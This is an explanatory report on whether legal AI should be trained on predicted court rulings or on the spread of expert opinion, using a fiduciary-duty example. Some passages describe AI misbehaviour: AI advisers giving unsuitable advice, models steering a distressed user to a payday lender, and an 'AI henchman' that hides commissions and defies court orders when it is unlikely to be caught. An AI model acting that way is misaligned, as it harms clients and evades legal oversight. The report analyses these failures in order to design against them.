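# Predicted Court Rulings and the Spread of Expert Opinion as Training Targets for Legal AI

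## What are the two training targets?

A training target is the quantity that developers train a machine-learning model to output for a given set of facts. For a model that sorts photographs, the target is usually the name of the object in the picture. Choosing a target is harder for a model that judges whether conduct is lawful, because competent lawyers often disagree about the same conduct and courts have ruled on only a small part of what people do. This report considers two targets. The ruling probability is the chance that a named court or regulator would decide a certain way given the facts. The opinion share is the fraction of qualified lawyers who would give a certain answer if asked for their own view. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, and either could be mistaken for "the probability that this is illegal", but they can differ widely for the same facts.

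The choice matters more now that researchers want AI systems to obey the law as well as answer questions about it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, which aims to build systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. One reason it gives for turning to law is that people who cannot agree whether an act is moral often still have a formal process for deciding whether it is lawful. A developer who relies on that process has to turn it into training data. The paper lists five design decisions for a system that follows legal rules: the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation, the level of assurance and the means of enforcement. It does not list the choice of whose answers the model should learn from.

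When nearly all lawyers would agree on a case, a single label does no harm, and the choice between the two targets hardly matters. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether chatbots keep to their assigned role, includes an example in which a chatbot playing a financial adviser told a client to move $500,000 into a savings account, sell appreciated assets and adopt a detailed portfolio. The chatbot had not asked about the client's goals, risk tolerance or time horizon. The judge that grades the answers called this a "clear breach" of fiduciary duty, the legal duty of someone entrusted with another person's affairs to put that person's interests first. Few lawyers would object, since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment advisers, wrote in a 2019 interpretation of this duty that an adviser should at a minimum make a reasonable inquiry into a retail client's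 finances, experience and goals.

### A recommendation that splits ten lawyers

In a harder case, an investment firm operates an AI financial adviser. A retail client asks where to put her savings, and the system recommends the firm's own fund, which costs more than comparable funds. The firm earns a commission on the sale but discloses it only in a linked document. Ten lawyers who specialise in fiduciary law read these facts, and six of them find a breach of fiduciary duty and four do not.

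The fiduciary duty here belongs to the firm. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI itself. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) assigns the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour to whoever controls the system.

Both groups of lawyers can find support in the SEC interpretation. The four can cite its treatment of cost as one factor among many, which lets an adviser recommend a more expensive product if other factors outweigh the price. The six can cite its rule on conflicts of interest. According to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SEC Releases Final Interpretation of the Standard of Conduct*, an adviser must eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent, and even then disclosure and consent do not by themselves satisfy the duty to act in the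 client's best interest. Specialists can disagree about whether a link that many clients will never open counts as full and fair disclosure.

The case is invented, but it is close to real ones. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* reports that the SEC has settled charges of this general kind with an automated adviser. Language models can also steer people towards products that make money for someone else. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), two older OpenAI models recommended a payday lender to a financially distressed user in all 200 trials.

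*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Commonwealth Equity Services, LLC* (2025), a decision of the federal appeals court for the First Circuit, concerned an adviser that took a share of the fees mutual funds paid to its clearing broker, the firm that carried out its trades. Until 2018, parts of the adviser's client brochure said only that it "may" receive such payments. A district judge thought the case had only one reasonable answer, found the adviser liable without a trial, and ordered it to pay roughly $93 million. The appeals court vacated that judgment. As Morgan Lewis' *First Circuit Vacates $93 Million Judgment for SEC* (2025) explains, the three appeals judges thought a jury could reasonably decide either way on whether the adviser owed its clients more detail and whether that detail was material, meaning that it would have changed the clients' minds. The parties settled before a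 jury decided. The SEC's *Commonwealth Equity Services, LLC d/b/a Commonwealth Financial Network* (2026) announces a final judgment by consent, and Simpson Thacher's *SEC Settles with Adviser Over Revenue Sharing* (2026) gives the terms, a $5 million penalty with no admission or denial of the allegations.

For the AI adviser's recommendation, the opinion share for breach is 0.6, estimated from ten lawyers. The ruling probability is undefined until someone names the resolver, the institution whose decision settles the question with authority. The resolver might be a federal court or the regulator, the SEC. McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC charges firm for alleged conflicts disclosure failures* describes SEC findings that a firm kept 30% of certain clients' assets in cash partly to benefit its affiliates, and did not disclose the conflict. Suppose the resolver is a court that would find breach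 in 80 of 100 cases like this one, so the ruling probability is 0.8. The lawyers' six-to-four split does not determine this probability, and it could be different for another court.

An expert forecast, which is an expert's estimate of the ruling probability, is a third number that is easily confused with both targets. A lawyer may put the chance of a breach ruling at 75% while believing that the firm did nothing legally wrong.

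### How a model learns from labels

The standard procedure is supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each of which pairs a description of facts with an answer, called the label. The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, and it uses the facts to compute a probability q that the label is "breach". A loss function then compares q with the actual label and produces a number that is larger when the fit is worse. The training program goes through all the examples repeatedly, adjusting the values slightly each time to lower the loss. If training goes well, the model gives sensible outputs for facts that were not in the examples.

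Cross-entropy is the usual loss function for this work. For a yes-or-no question, the loss is −ln q when the label is "breach" and −ln(1 − q) when the label is "no breach", where q is the model's output and ln is the natural logarithm. An output of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51 if the label is "breach" and 0.92 if it is "no breach". An output of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 or 4.61, so the loss is very large for confident mistakes. The same calculation applies to language models, which output a probability for each possible next word, with q as the probability of the word "breach".

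When ten lawyers label the same set of facts, a majority vote is usually used to reduce their labels to one. The running example is then labelled "breach", even though four of the ten lawyers disagreed. A case in which all ten say breach gets the same label, and training pushes the output towards 1 in both cases. The training data lose the information that four qualified people disagreed and that the case therefore needs care.

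A soft label records the whole distribution of answers, here 0.6 for breach and 0.4 for no breach, whereas a majority vote keeps only the most common answer. The training loss becomes the average of the losses for the two answers, weighted by those shares. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared otherwise identical classifiers trained on soft labels and on majority labels, using three collections in which people often disagree: ambiguous photographs, ratings of politeness, and pairs of sentences where the task is to say whether one follows from the other. With soft labels, accuracy rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two. The larger gain was in how closely the outputs matched the spread of human answers. The distance between the two fell by 32% for photographs, 16% for politeness and 13%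 for sentence pairs. (The abstract gives 32% as the average, but the results support that figure only for photographs.) None of this is legal material, so the size of the gain may not carry over to law, but a majority vote loses information about disagreement there too, as a matter of arithmetic.

Another option is an annotator-specific model, which predicts each labeller's answer separately. For the running example, it would have ten outputs, one per lawyer, and their average would estimate the opinion share. It also preserves information about who disagrees with whom. A soft label of 0.6 cannot show, for example, that the six lawyers who say breach all used to work for a regulator. Such methods, and ways of collecting the answers, form a research field of their own.

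### The source of the labels decides what the model learns

Suppose that a fraction p of the labels for some set of facts is "breach". The average cross-entropy loss of an output q is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The loss falls as the output q rises toward p and grows once q passes it, so the best possible output is the label frequency p. Singh and colleagues reach the same result by splitting the loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how mixed they are, which the model cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance measure used for the percentages above, which is zero only when the output matches the label frequency exactly.

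The derivation does not depend on who produced the labels, which is the central technical fact about the two targets. The table gives the average loss of four possible outputs for the running example under three sources of labels. It keeps the made-up figure of 80% for rulings.

| Model's output for "breach" | Lawyers' answers (60% breach) | Rulings (80% breach) | Majority vote (100% breach) |
|---|---|---|---|
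| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.592 | 0.511 |
| 0.80 | 0.778 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.929 | 0.010 |

Every column uses the same facts, model and loss function. When the model is trained on lawyers' answers, the loss is lowest at an output of 0.60, so the model learns the opinion share. When it is trained on rulings, the loss is lowest at 0.80, so it learns the ruling probability. When it is trained on the majority vote, the loss keeps falling as the output approaches 1, so it learns neither.

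The target depends just as much on the question put to the lawyers, so a small change in a survey's wording can change the target even if the code stays the same. If a developer asks the same ten people how likely a court is to find breach, and uses their percentages as soft labels, the best output becomes their average forecast.

A model can also learn the distribution of expert opinion from single labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) proved in *Same Target, Different Basins* that training on one label at a time, drawn at random from the distribution, has the same expected loss as training on the full distribution. If q is the model's predicted probability of breach and p is the share of lawyers who find a breach, the gradient on the model's raw output is q − 1 for a "breach" label and q for a "no breach" label, which averages to q − p. In the running example, the model sees "breach" about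 six times in ten and still moves toward 0.6, but its updates are noisier. The extra variance is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, and it is zero when the lawyers are unanimous.

This equivalence matters most for rulings. Ten lawyers can all answer the same question, but a court ordinarily decides a case only once, and the resulting label is just "breach" or "no breach". A model trained on rulings can learn a probability only by pooling similar cases. In effect, it learns how often the court found breach among cases that look alike on the facts it receives. If there are few such cases, or if training continues until the model has memorised individual outcomes, its outputs move towards 0 and 1 and no longer match any frequency.

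Lawyers' answers have a sampling problem too. An estimate of six out of ten has a standard error of about 0.15, so the share among all fiduciary lawyers could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a similar problem with photographs. When they kept only ten human answers per image, training on those answers one by one came closer to the full distribution than training on a soft label computed from the same ten, with a loss of 0.537 against 0.579. Their explanation is that a fraction computed from so few answers can be inaccurate. Training on individual answers reduced this problem but did not make up for the small sample.

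Singh and colleagues go further, arguing that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct thing to learn and should not be treated as a noisy reading of a hidden true label. This is persuasive for politeness and blurred photographs, because nobody has the authority to settle the matter. Courts do have the authority to settle legal questions, so a developer who wants to predict a ruling has to treat lawyers' answers as evidence of what the court will do, however carefully the training preserves those answers.

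### Scoring the outputs

The Brier score measures how good a model's probabilities are. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where breach is 1 and no breach is 0, so lower is better. An output of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the outcome is breach and 0.36 if it is not, and a model that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. If the model outputs q and the real frequency of breach is p, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Like cross-entropy, it is lowest when the output equals the real frequency. No model can remove the p(1 − p) term, which is 0.24 for a six-to-four split. A Brier score never exceeds 1, whereas the cross-entropy loss for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

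Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. To measure it, researchers group predictions by stated probability and compare each group's average probability with how often the events happened. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's full-distribution experiment, training on majority labels instead of soft labels harmed calibration much more than accuracy. Accuracy was 85.7% with majority labels and 86.9% with soft labels, but the average calibration error was 0.070 with majority labels and 0.019 with soft labels.

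A model that gives every case the overall rate of breach findings is perfectly calibrated but useless to a client with a particular problem. Calibration also depends on which event the model is predicting. An output of 0.6 for cases like the running example is right if the event is "a lawyer picked at random says breach", but 20 percentage points too low if the event is "the court finds breach" and the illustrative 80% holds.

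### Both targets in one sentence

The case for training AI on law owes much to *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023; first circulated in 2022). Nay starts from a familiar problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. No one can specify in advance the value of every action in every situation. Contracts have the same problem because the parties cannot foresee everything, so the law supplies standards such as reasonableness and fiduciary duty. Courts and regulators apply these standards to particular facts, producing examples a model can learn from. Nay illustrates this with fiduciary duty, proposing to turn case law, regulatory guidance and "gold-standard" human labels into structured data from which a model could learn correct and incorrect fiduciary behaviour.

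Nay's argument for law rests largely on the claim that its answers can be checked. Values could also come from surveys, crowd workers who label ethical situations, or the beliefs of AI developers, but Nay objects that none of these has an authoritative way to combine people's preferences into one answer. Ethical theories have no agreed test either. Law, according to Nay, has "verifiable resolutions", which are described in the abstract as "ultimately obtained from a court opinion, but short of that, elicited from legal experts."

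That sentence contains both training targets. A model trained on its first half, court opinions, learns the probability of a ruling, while one trained on its second half learns either the share of experts who hold an opinion or their average forecast, depending on what the experts were asked. The word "ultimately" ranks the court above the experts, which suggests that they are substitutes for the court and should be forecasting its rulings. The phrase "gold-standard" suggests that the experts' own judgment is good enough to learn from. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes famously held that a statement of legal duty is a prediction of what courts will do. If so, these two readings differ little, because a lawyer giving an opinion is already making a forecast.

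A court opinion settles a dispute even when the judges are divided, because the majority's answer binds the parties, but no such rule settles disagreement among experts. No court has ruled on the AI adviser's recommendation, so under Nay's formula the developer has to turn to the experts, who are split six to four.

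## Is law a prediction of what courts will do?

If Holmes was right that a legal duty is a prediction of what courts will do, a ruling on the AI adviser's recommendation could show which of the two groups of lawyers forecast better. If he was wrong, the lawyers are applying the law to the facts, as the court does, rather than forecasting.

### The bad man's question

Holmes begins *The Path of the Law* (1897) by arguing that people pay lawyers for predictions. Judges can call on the whole power of the state to carry out their judgments, and people want to know when they risk facing that power. Lawyers base their predictions on statutes, treatises and six centuries of case reports, and general rules make the predictions easier to remember. A lawyer describing a contract dispute leaves out that the client wore a white hat at the signing, because the hat won't affect what the court does.

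Holmes then defines a legal duty as "nothing but a prediction" that a person who does or fails to do certain things will suffer for it by a court's judgment. To defend this definition, he imagines a bad man who does not care about ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Some legal writers derive the law from reason or moral principles. The bad man does not care about these derivations, but he does want to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do. Holmes says he is "much of this mind".

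Holmes uses the bad man, who cares only about consequences, to separate law from morality. Legal language borrows moral words such as duty, malice and negligence, and Holmes thought that lawyers slide from the legal meaning to the moral one without noticing. He therefore asks what difference the word makes to the bad man. A fine and a tax of the same amount on the same act look alike to him. A duty to keep a contract means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes admits an exception for the few cases in which a court will order people to perform a contract and jail them if they refuse, but he declines to build a general theory on it.

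Holmes denied that this was cynical. He called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life" and asked his audience to take the bad man's view only in order to learn the law. A generous reader can therefore treat the essay as advice on method, but its sentences about duty are unqualified definitions. Under Holmes's definition, a belief about legal wrong is a belief about what the court will do, so a lawyer who expects a breach ruling but thinks the firm did nothing legally wrong is contradicting herself. Yet lawyers often say such things, and their clients understand them.

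### Duties that nobody will enforce

The best-known reply to Holmes is in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart objected to Holmes's definition of duty, but he was a sympathetic critic. In an earlier article, Hart (1958) wrote that Holmes was a "heroic figure in jurisprudence" to English readers and defended a view they shared.

Hart's chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* gives the simplest objection. A man has a duty to report for military service, but he has bribed the court, so there is no chance that he will suffer for staying at home. If "duty" meant a likelihood of suffering, saying that he still has a duty would be a contradiction. It plainly isn't, so the definition fails.

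This objection barely affects the ruling probability, which is the chance that a court would reach a particular decision if it decided the case. Suppose that one in twenty recommendations like the AI adviser's ever reaches a court, and that the court would find breach in 80% of them. The bad man's risk is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, but the ruling probability is still 80%. A developer who wants lawful conduct needs the ruling probability. A developer who labelled every unchallenged recommendation "no breach" would accidentally train a model on the bad man's risk. The bribed court is a separate problem, which calls for limits on what a prediction may take into account.

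Hart's deeper objection is that predictions leave out the reasons law gives people to act. He describes an observer who watches a traffic signal and concludes that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. The prediction is accurate, but the observer misses that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop, and treat driving through it as a justification for criticism or punishment. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view. Most officials, lawyers and ordinary citizens take it towards most laws, whereas the bad man never does. Hart also asks why legal theory should care less about the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what it is, than about the bad man.

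A training target can leave out the internal point of view, even though a definition of law that did so would be a poor one, because a model's output does not determine what a system does with that output. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) rely on much the same distinction in *Law-Following AI*. They want developers to design AI agents, meaning systems that carry out computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, to refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is modeled on Holmes's bad man and obeys the law only when getting caught would harm its user more than the violation would help.

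The henchman and the law-following agent could use the same predictor. If it output 0.8 for the fund recommendation, the henchman would multiply that by the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, and might well go ahead. The law-following agent would treat the 0.8 as a reason not to make the recommendation. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI system can truly accept a rule in Hart's sense. For their purposes, it is enough that developers can make it act like someone who does. Hart's objection therefore applies to how an agent acts on a prediction, which the developer has to design separately.

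### Judges who predict and judges who decide

Another of Hart's objections, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, is that the prediction theory can at best describe what private people and their advisers say about the law, not a court's own statements. A judge deciding whether the firm breached its duty gets no help from a forecast of her own ruling, since she has no basis for the forecast until she has some other ground for deciding.

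Lower courts sometimes predict how higher courts will rule. When a federal court in the United States has to apply state law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive, it makes an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. *Predicting, Up and Down*, an article based on a survey of nearly 200 sitting US judges, uses the term "predicting up" for forecasts of what a later legal decision-maker will do. It distinguishes these from forecasts about the people a decision affects, such as whether a defendant will appear in court.

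In *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995), the constitutional scholar Michael Dorf worried that a court that forecasts the votes of the particular judges above it makes the law depend on who those judges are, whereas the rule of law is supposed to mean government by rules. The same worry applies to a trained model, which will use a judge's name or politics if they are in its data and help lower the loss.

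Even where lower courts predict what higher courts will do, some court must eventually decide on other grounds. Prediction therefore cannot be the whole of law, but predicted rulings can still serve as a training target as long as the system making the predictions is not the court. An AI adviser has no power to settle what fiduciary duty requires, so it can predict a court's ruling without circular reasoning. The reasoning would become circular if judges began to follow a model trained on their own past rulings. Each new ruling would then partly copy the model's output, and later models would be trained on those rulings.

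Hart also allows prediction a substantial role. Every general rule has what he calls open texture, meaning that its wording leaves some cases unsettled. In those cases, he writes, often the most anyone can usefully offer is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". One such case seems to be whether a link that few clients open counts as full and fair disclosure.

He adds that such predictions usually rest on something other than prediction. People can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because they know that the player accepts the rules of chess. A spectator who had only watched a thousand games could make the same prediction, but would have less basis for one if an unfamiliar piece appeared on the board. Similarly, a model trained on rulings may learn the rule that judges apply or only the patterns that usually accompany it, and its loss on familiar cases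 may be equally low either way.

### Final rulings can still be mistaken

Hart rejects the slogan "the law is what the courts say it is." He argues that the highest court can get the law wrong, even though nobody inside the legal system can overturn its decision in a case. He compares the court to an official scorer in cricket. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint a scorer whose word is final, the score becomes whatever the scorer records, but the rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A drunk scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts.

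Hart describes a hypothetical game called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game the scorer could not make a mistake, and the players' statements about the score could only be predictions of the scorer's rulings. In ordinary cricket the players apply the scoring rule, as the scorer does, but their answers have no official effect. When the scorer disagrees with a player, Hart thinks it would be absurd to say that the player made a false prediction.

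The ten lawyers are like the cricketers. If a court later finds that the firm breached its duty, its decision settles the dispute, but it does not show that the four lawyers who disagreed were bad forecasters, because they had made no forecast. This is the best philosophical reason to treat the opinion share as a target in its own right instead of a poor estimate of the ruling probability.

Mistaken rulings also make the ruling probability a somewhat worse training target, because the loss function treats them exactly like correct ones. If courts fail to recognise a clear kind of breach 5 times in 100, the best output for that kind of case is 0.95 instead of 1. A system that refuses to act when the output is above 0.5 would still behave correctly, so scattered mistakes do little harm. Consistent mistakes are more serious. If courts regularly excuse something that the rule plainly forbids,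 the model's output for that conduct moves towards 0, and nothing in the training data marks this as an error.

Appeals catch some mistakes, as in the Commonwealth case, but there is no appeal from the highest court. Hart notes that courts, unlike scorers, can set precedents. A high court's mistaken reading may bind later courts, and if it does, a model that has learned that reading has learned the current law. Training on mistaken rulings therefore probably does the most damage when they are trial rulings that nobody appealed and no later court has to follow.

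### Do hard cases have right answers?

Hart's scorer can make a mistake only where the rule has a settled meaning. Hart thought that in the area of open texture, existing law gives no complete answer and the judge has limited discretion to make new law. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* traces this view through *The Concept of Law* and into the postscript added in its second edition in 1994.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the view that law is a prediction of what courts will do. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he described how an ideal judge would decide a hard case. The judge first discards any interpretation that fits too little of the existing record of statutes and decisions. If several interpretations remain, the judge chooses the one that shows the record in its best moral light. One of Dworkin's main examples is an English case about a mother who suffered shock at a hospital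 after a road accident killed one of her children. Earlier decisions had compensated people who saw an accident or came upon it soon afterwards, and more than one principle could explain those decisions. Dworkin held that nearly every hard case has one right answer, even though nobody can prove it and good judges may miss it.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a judge's problem with an AI model's. Precedents guide a judge much as training data guide a model, and either record may support more than one answer to a new question. When it does, the choice must rest on something beyond the record. Caputo thinks developers who want to give models values for this purpose can learn from Dworkin's account of how principles and past cases work together.

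In Dworkin's favour, lawyers and judges argue hard cases as if there were an answer to find. And if the judge makes new law, the losing side is unfairly penalised for breaking a rule that did not exist when it acted. But Dworkin's method asks judges for a moral judgment, and well-informed judges disagree about morality too. It is hard to see what would make one of their answers the law before any court had adopted it. Holmes had already mocked the idea that a dissenting judge has simply made an error in calculation. He thought a decision on such a question can only embody "the preference of a given body in a given time and place."

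How an AI adviser should interpret the opinion share and the ruling probability depends on whether Hart or Dworkin is right. If Hart is right, there may be no fact about whether the unread link was good enough until a court decides, and a ruling probability of 0.8 is a forecast of a choice the court has not yet made. If Dworkin is right, either the six lawyers or the four are mistaken, and the court may be mistaken too. Both numbers would then be indirect evidence of the right answer.

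This is not a strong objection to either training target, because nobody can supply right answers as labels. Even a right answer to a hard case is one more opinion added to the other ten if it comes from an expert, and a ruling if it comes from a court. The remaining option is to let the AI system work out the answer for itself, as Dworkin's ideal judge would.

### The case for predicted rulings

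In the research agenda at the end of their article, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the option of an AI agent acting on its own considered judgment of what the law requires. Its reading of the statutes and cases might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions, and if it were ready to act on them, it could threaten the stability of the legal order. In other cases it might conclude that the law is indeterminate, which would leave it without an answer.

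They find it more appealing for the agent to act on its prediction of how a court would decide. This would tie the agent's decisions to "an existing human source of interpretative authority". Courts can settle a question even when the law is disputed or unclear. In American legal culture, their interpretations also carry weight beyond the parties to a case, although some scholars deny that the courts have the last word over the other branches of government.

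O'Keefe and colleagues briefly answer the philosophical criticism of Holmes in a footnote, writing that even if the prediction theory is wrong about the nature of law, people may still be justified in using it to decide how to act when the law is uncertain. This is the most important reply for the choice of training target. Hart's arguments are mostly about what a legal duty is, which is a different problem from how to act before a legal question is settled when you have no authority to settle it yourself. A lawyer can believe that the firm's disclosure was adequate, expect a court to disagree, and tell the firm to change it without relying on any theory of law.

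Predictions may also help people tell whether an agent is honestly trying to follow the law or only producing excuses, which is another difficulty that O'Keefe and colleagues raise. Later rulings can show that an agent's forecasts were repeatedly wrong. An agent's own interpretation of the law is harder to check, because its developer can always defend it as a respectable minority view.

Some of these reasons also support using lawyers' opinions as a training target. Having to match the views of ten specialists would also correct an agent's eccentric theory of fiduciary duty. But the specialists lack the authority to settle anything, so the case for preferring courts depends on how much that authority should count.

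Prediction also fails where courts do not rule. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many legal rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court in a form it could decide. A developer could ask how an imaginary court would rule on them, but would have no real decisions with which to train or test the model. Unlike Hart's objection about the bribed court, this problem affects the training target as much as the definition of law. Lawyers can still give their views on such questions, so a developer could at least measure the opinion share.

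If every law-following agent deferred to the courts, one district judge might change the behaviour of all of them at once, and that judge's mistakes or unusual philosophy would spread much further than they do today. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law that governs these agents first to a panel of district judges picked at random from around the country. They also think that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. Agents that never risked an adverse ruling would give courts fewer chances to reconsider a rule and developers fewer new rulings to learn from.

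### Explanation and judgment

In August 2025 more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields met in Cambridge to discuss the proposal. The report of that meeting, by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, lists predicting judgments among the crucial tasks for a law-following agent but calls it "not the whole picture", because legal systems also depend on explanations. People who want to contest a decision or hold someone liable for it need to know the grounds for it. The investment firm would learn from an output of 0.8 that it has a problem, but not whether to lower the fund's price, give up the commission or move the disclosure to the first page.

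One remedy in the workshop report is the argument graph, a symbolic map of how legal arguments connect to one another and to a conclusion. A reader can use it to check each step. Researchers have used such graphs to analyse US trade secret law and the rules on who owns a wild animal, and are now trying to combine them with language models. A developer can therefore add explanations to a system that predicts rulings, so the objection is only a reason not to rely on the ruling probability alone. It applies equally to the opinion share, which is also a number without an explanation.

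Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that no added explanation would be enough for a judge. The paper imagines a "syntax monster" that can predict every judge's decisions word for word from statistical patterns in earlier texts. People make the monster a judge, and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Its written opinion, including the reasons, is identical to the one a good human judge would have produced. But if Tom asks why he really has to pay, the true answer is that certain patterns of characters tend to follow certain others. That may explain the output, but it offers no justification for the order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that a perfect prediction of a good judge's decision is not a judgment, because a legal system worth having requires judges to decide based on reasons.

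The American law professor Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view. He argues that an AI judge would be good enough if it wrote persuasive legal arguments, whatever process produced them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in many cases nobody knows the right outcome in advance, and several outcomes could be defended afterwards. The court's answer in such a case is acceptable partly because it came from a process of deciding for reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi describes a system that drops this requirement as "Holmesian". Such a system is possible, but we should not want to live under it.

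The argument depends on the premise that AI systems reach their outputs only through correlations. A critic can answer that human judgments come from neurons firing, which is no more a legal reason than a pattern of characters is. Ebrahimi Afrouzi responds that human reasoning takes place at a higher level than neurons and does not reduce to them, while an algorithm does reduce to the activity of its circuits. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thus assumes much of what the critic disputes. If reasoning can arise from brain cells, showing that it cannot arise from computation requires a further argument.

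Even if the premise is true, it rules out only some uses of predicted rulings. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that the monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist's reports already rest on causes and correlations. A system that tells the investment firm how a court would probably view its disclosure does similar work, and so does an AI adviser that checks its own recommendation before making it. The objection still applies when the output decides a matter for someone else who is owed a justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi extends it from court judgments to loan decisions, and it would also cover an AI system that rejected a client's complaint against the firm because a court would probably have done so.

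## Which court, on which facts, with what held fixed?

An investment firm that asks how a court would view its disclosure has left out most of the question. It has not named the court, or said what to assume about the evidence, the lawyers and the law in force. The figure of 0.8 for the AI adviser's recommendation depends on all of these. In full, the ruling probability is

P(breach ruling | facts, resolver, date of the law, case argued to judgment, no improper influence)

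where the vertical bar means "given". If a developer leaves one of these conditions open, the training data will fill it in. Someone who trains on district court judgments from 1995 to 2020 has chosen the district courts as the resolver and a blend of 25 years of law as the rule, perhaps without meaning to.

### Filling in the blanks

The facts are what actually happened, including what a court might never find out. Suppose the firm's logs show that almost no client opens the linked document. At a real trial the client's lawyer might fail to obtain the logs, which would improve the firm's chance of winning. The AI adviser has access to them, so its prediction should assume that the court does too. The wording of the facts also matters. "The client received a link to the disclosure" will probably get a lower output than "the client never saw the commission", so it is risky to let the adviser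 describe its own conduct.

The developer also has to specify in the facts who acted. Kolt and colleagues describe one approach in which an AI system follows the rules that would apply to a human in its place, whether or not those rules apply to the system. They point to recent statutes in California and New York that refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Under this approach, the AI adviser has to predict how a court would rule on an imaginary human adviser who made the same recommendation. Some legal wrongs require a state of mind, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it may be harder to decide whether an AI agent was negligent than whether it had a particular intent. The developer has to include the state of mind in the facts or restrict the model to rules that don't require one.

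The prediction normally uses the law in force on the day of the conduct. A client might sue three years later, after the rules have changed, but the adviser can't consult rules that don't exist yet. Fixing the date keeps guesses about future law out of a number meant to describe today's law.

"Argued to judgment" means that someone brings the case, nobody settles, and the court decides whether the firm breached its duty. A dismissal because the client sued too late leaves that question open. The condition should also assume competent lawyers on both sides. A client who can't afford a good lawyer may lose a case that a richer client would win, even though the firm's conduct is the same.

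### Why sanctions are the wrong label

A model trained on records of punishment would learn the bad man's risk, which is the chance of a sanction. Ranking the firm's options by that chance can put them in the wrong order. The figures in this table are invented, on the assumption that every breach ruling leads to a sanction.

| How the firm discloses its commission | Ruling probability | Chance that anyone brings a case | Chance of a sanction |
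|---|---|---|---|
| On the first page, in plain words | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| In a linked document | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| Nowhere | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Clients rarely complain about a commission they don't know about. An adviser that picked the option with the lowest chance of a sanction would therefore hide the commission altogether, even though a court would be most likely to condemn that option. This can happen without anyone programming the model to deceive clients, because cross-entropy training pushes its outputs towards the frequencies in the last column, which already reflect how hard each kind of breach is to detect.

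The same thing can happen with the choice of client. If people with $10,000 to invest sue less often than people with $10 million, the model's output will be lower for the small savers, and the adviser will recommend the expensive fund to them rather than to the wealthier clients.

O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent built this way an "AI henchman". They compare it to the philosopher David Luban's "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay what the court orders and then obstructs the people trying to collect. The henchman would also disobey a court order whenever it could do so without exposing its user to punishment for contempt.

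Sanctions are an even poorer label for government conduct. Immunity rules often protect American officials, particularly federal ones, from paying damages. A court can decide that an official violated someone's constitutional rights and still award nothing. A model trained on damages awards would treat that case as if the official had done nothing wrong.

### Courts as resolvers

Naming the court whose ruling will settle the prediction starts with choosing a jurisdiction. The client may live in Ohio while the firm is in Massachusetts and the servers are in Virginia. Kolt and colleagues list all three locations as possible grounds for choosing a jurisdiction, along with the location of anyone else the system affects. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice. If the firm may choose, it has a reason to prefer the most lenient court.

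The level of the court matters too, because courts at different levels decide different questions. The table covers the US federal courts and three kinds of advance answer from federal agencies.

| Resolver | What it decides | Whom the answer binds |
|---|---|---|
| District court | Whether this firm breached its duty | The parties |
| Appeals court | Whether the court below made an error that matters | The parties and, if the opinion is published, lower federal courts in its region and its own later panels |
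| Supreme Court | Usually a legal question on which other courts disagree | The parties and, on federal law, every court in the country |
| SEC staff, in a no-action letter | Whether they would recommend enforcement against a described plan | Nobody, formally |
| Internal Revenue Service, in a private letter ruling | How tax law applies to one taxpayer's described transaction | The tax service, in its dealings with that taxpayer |
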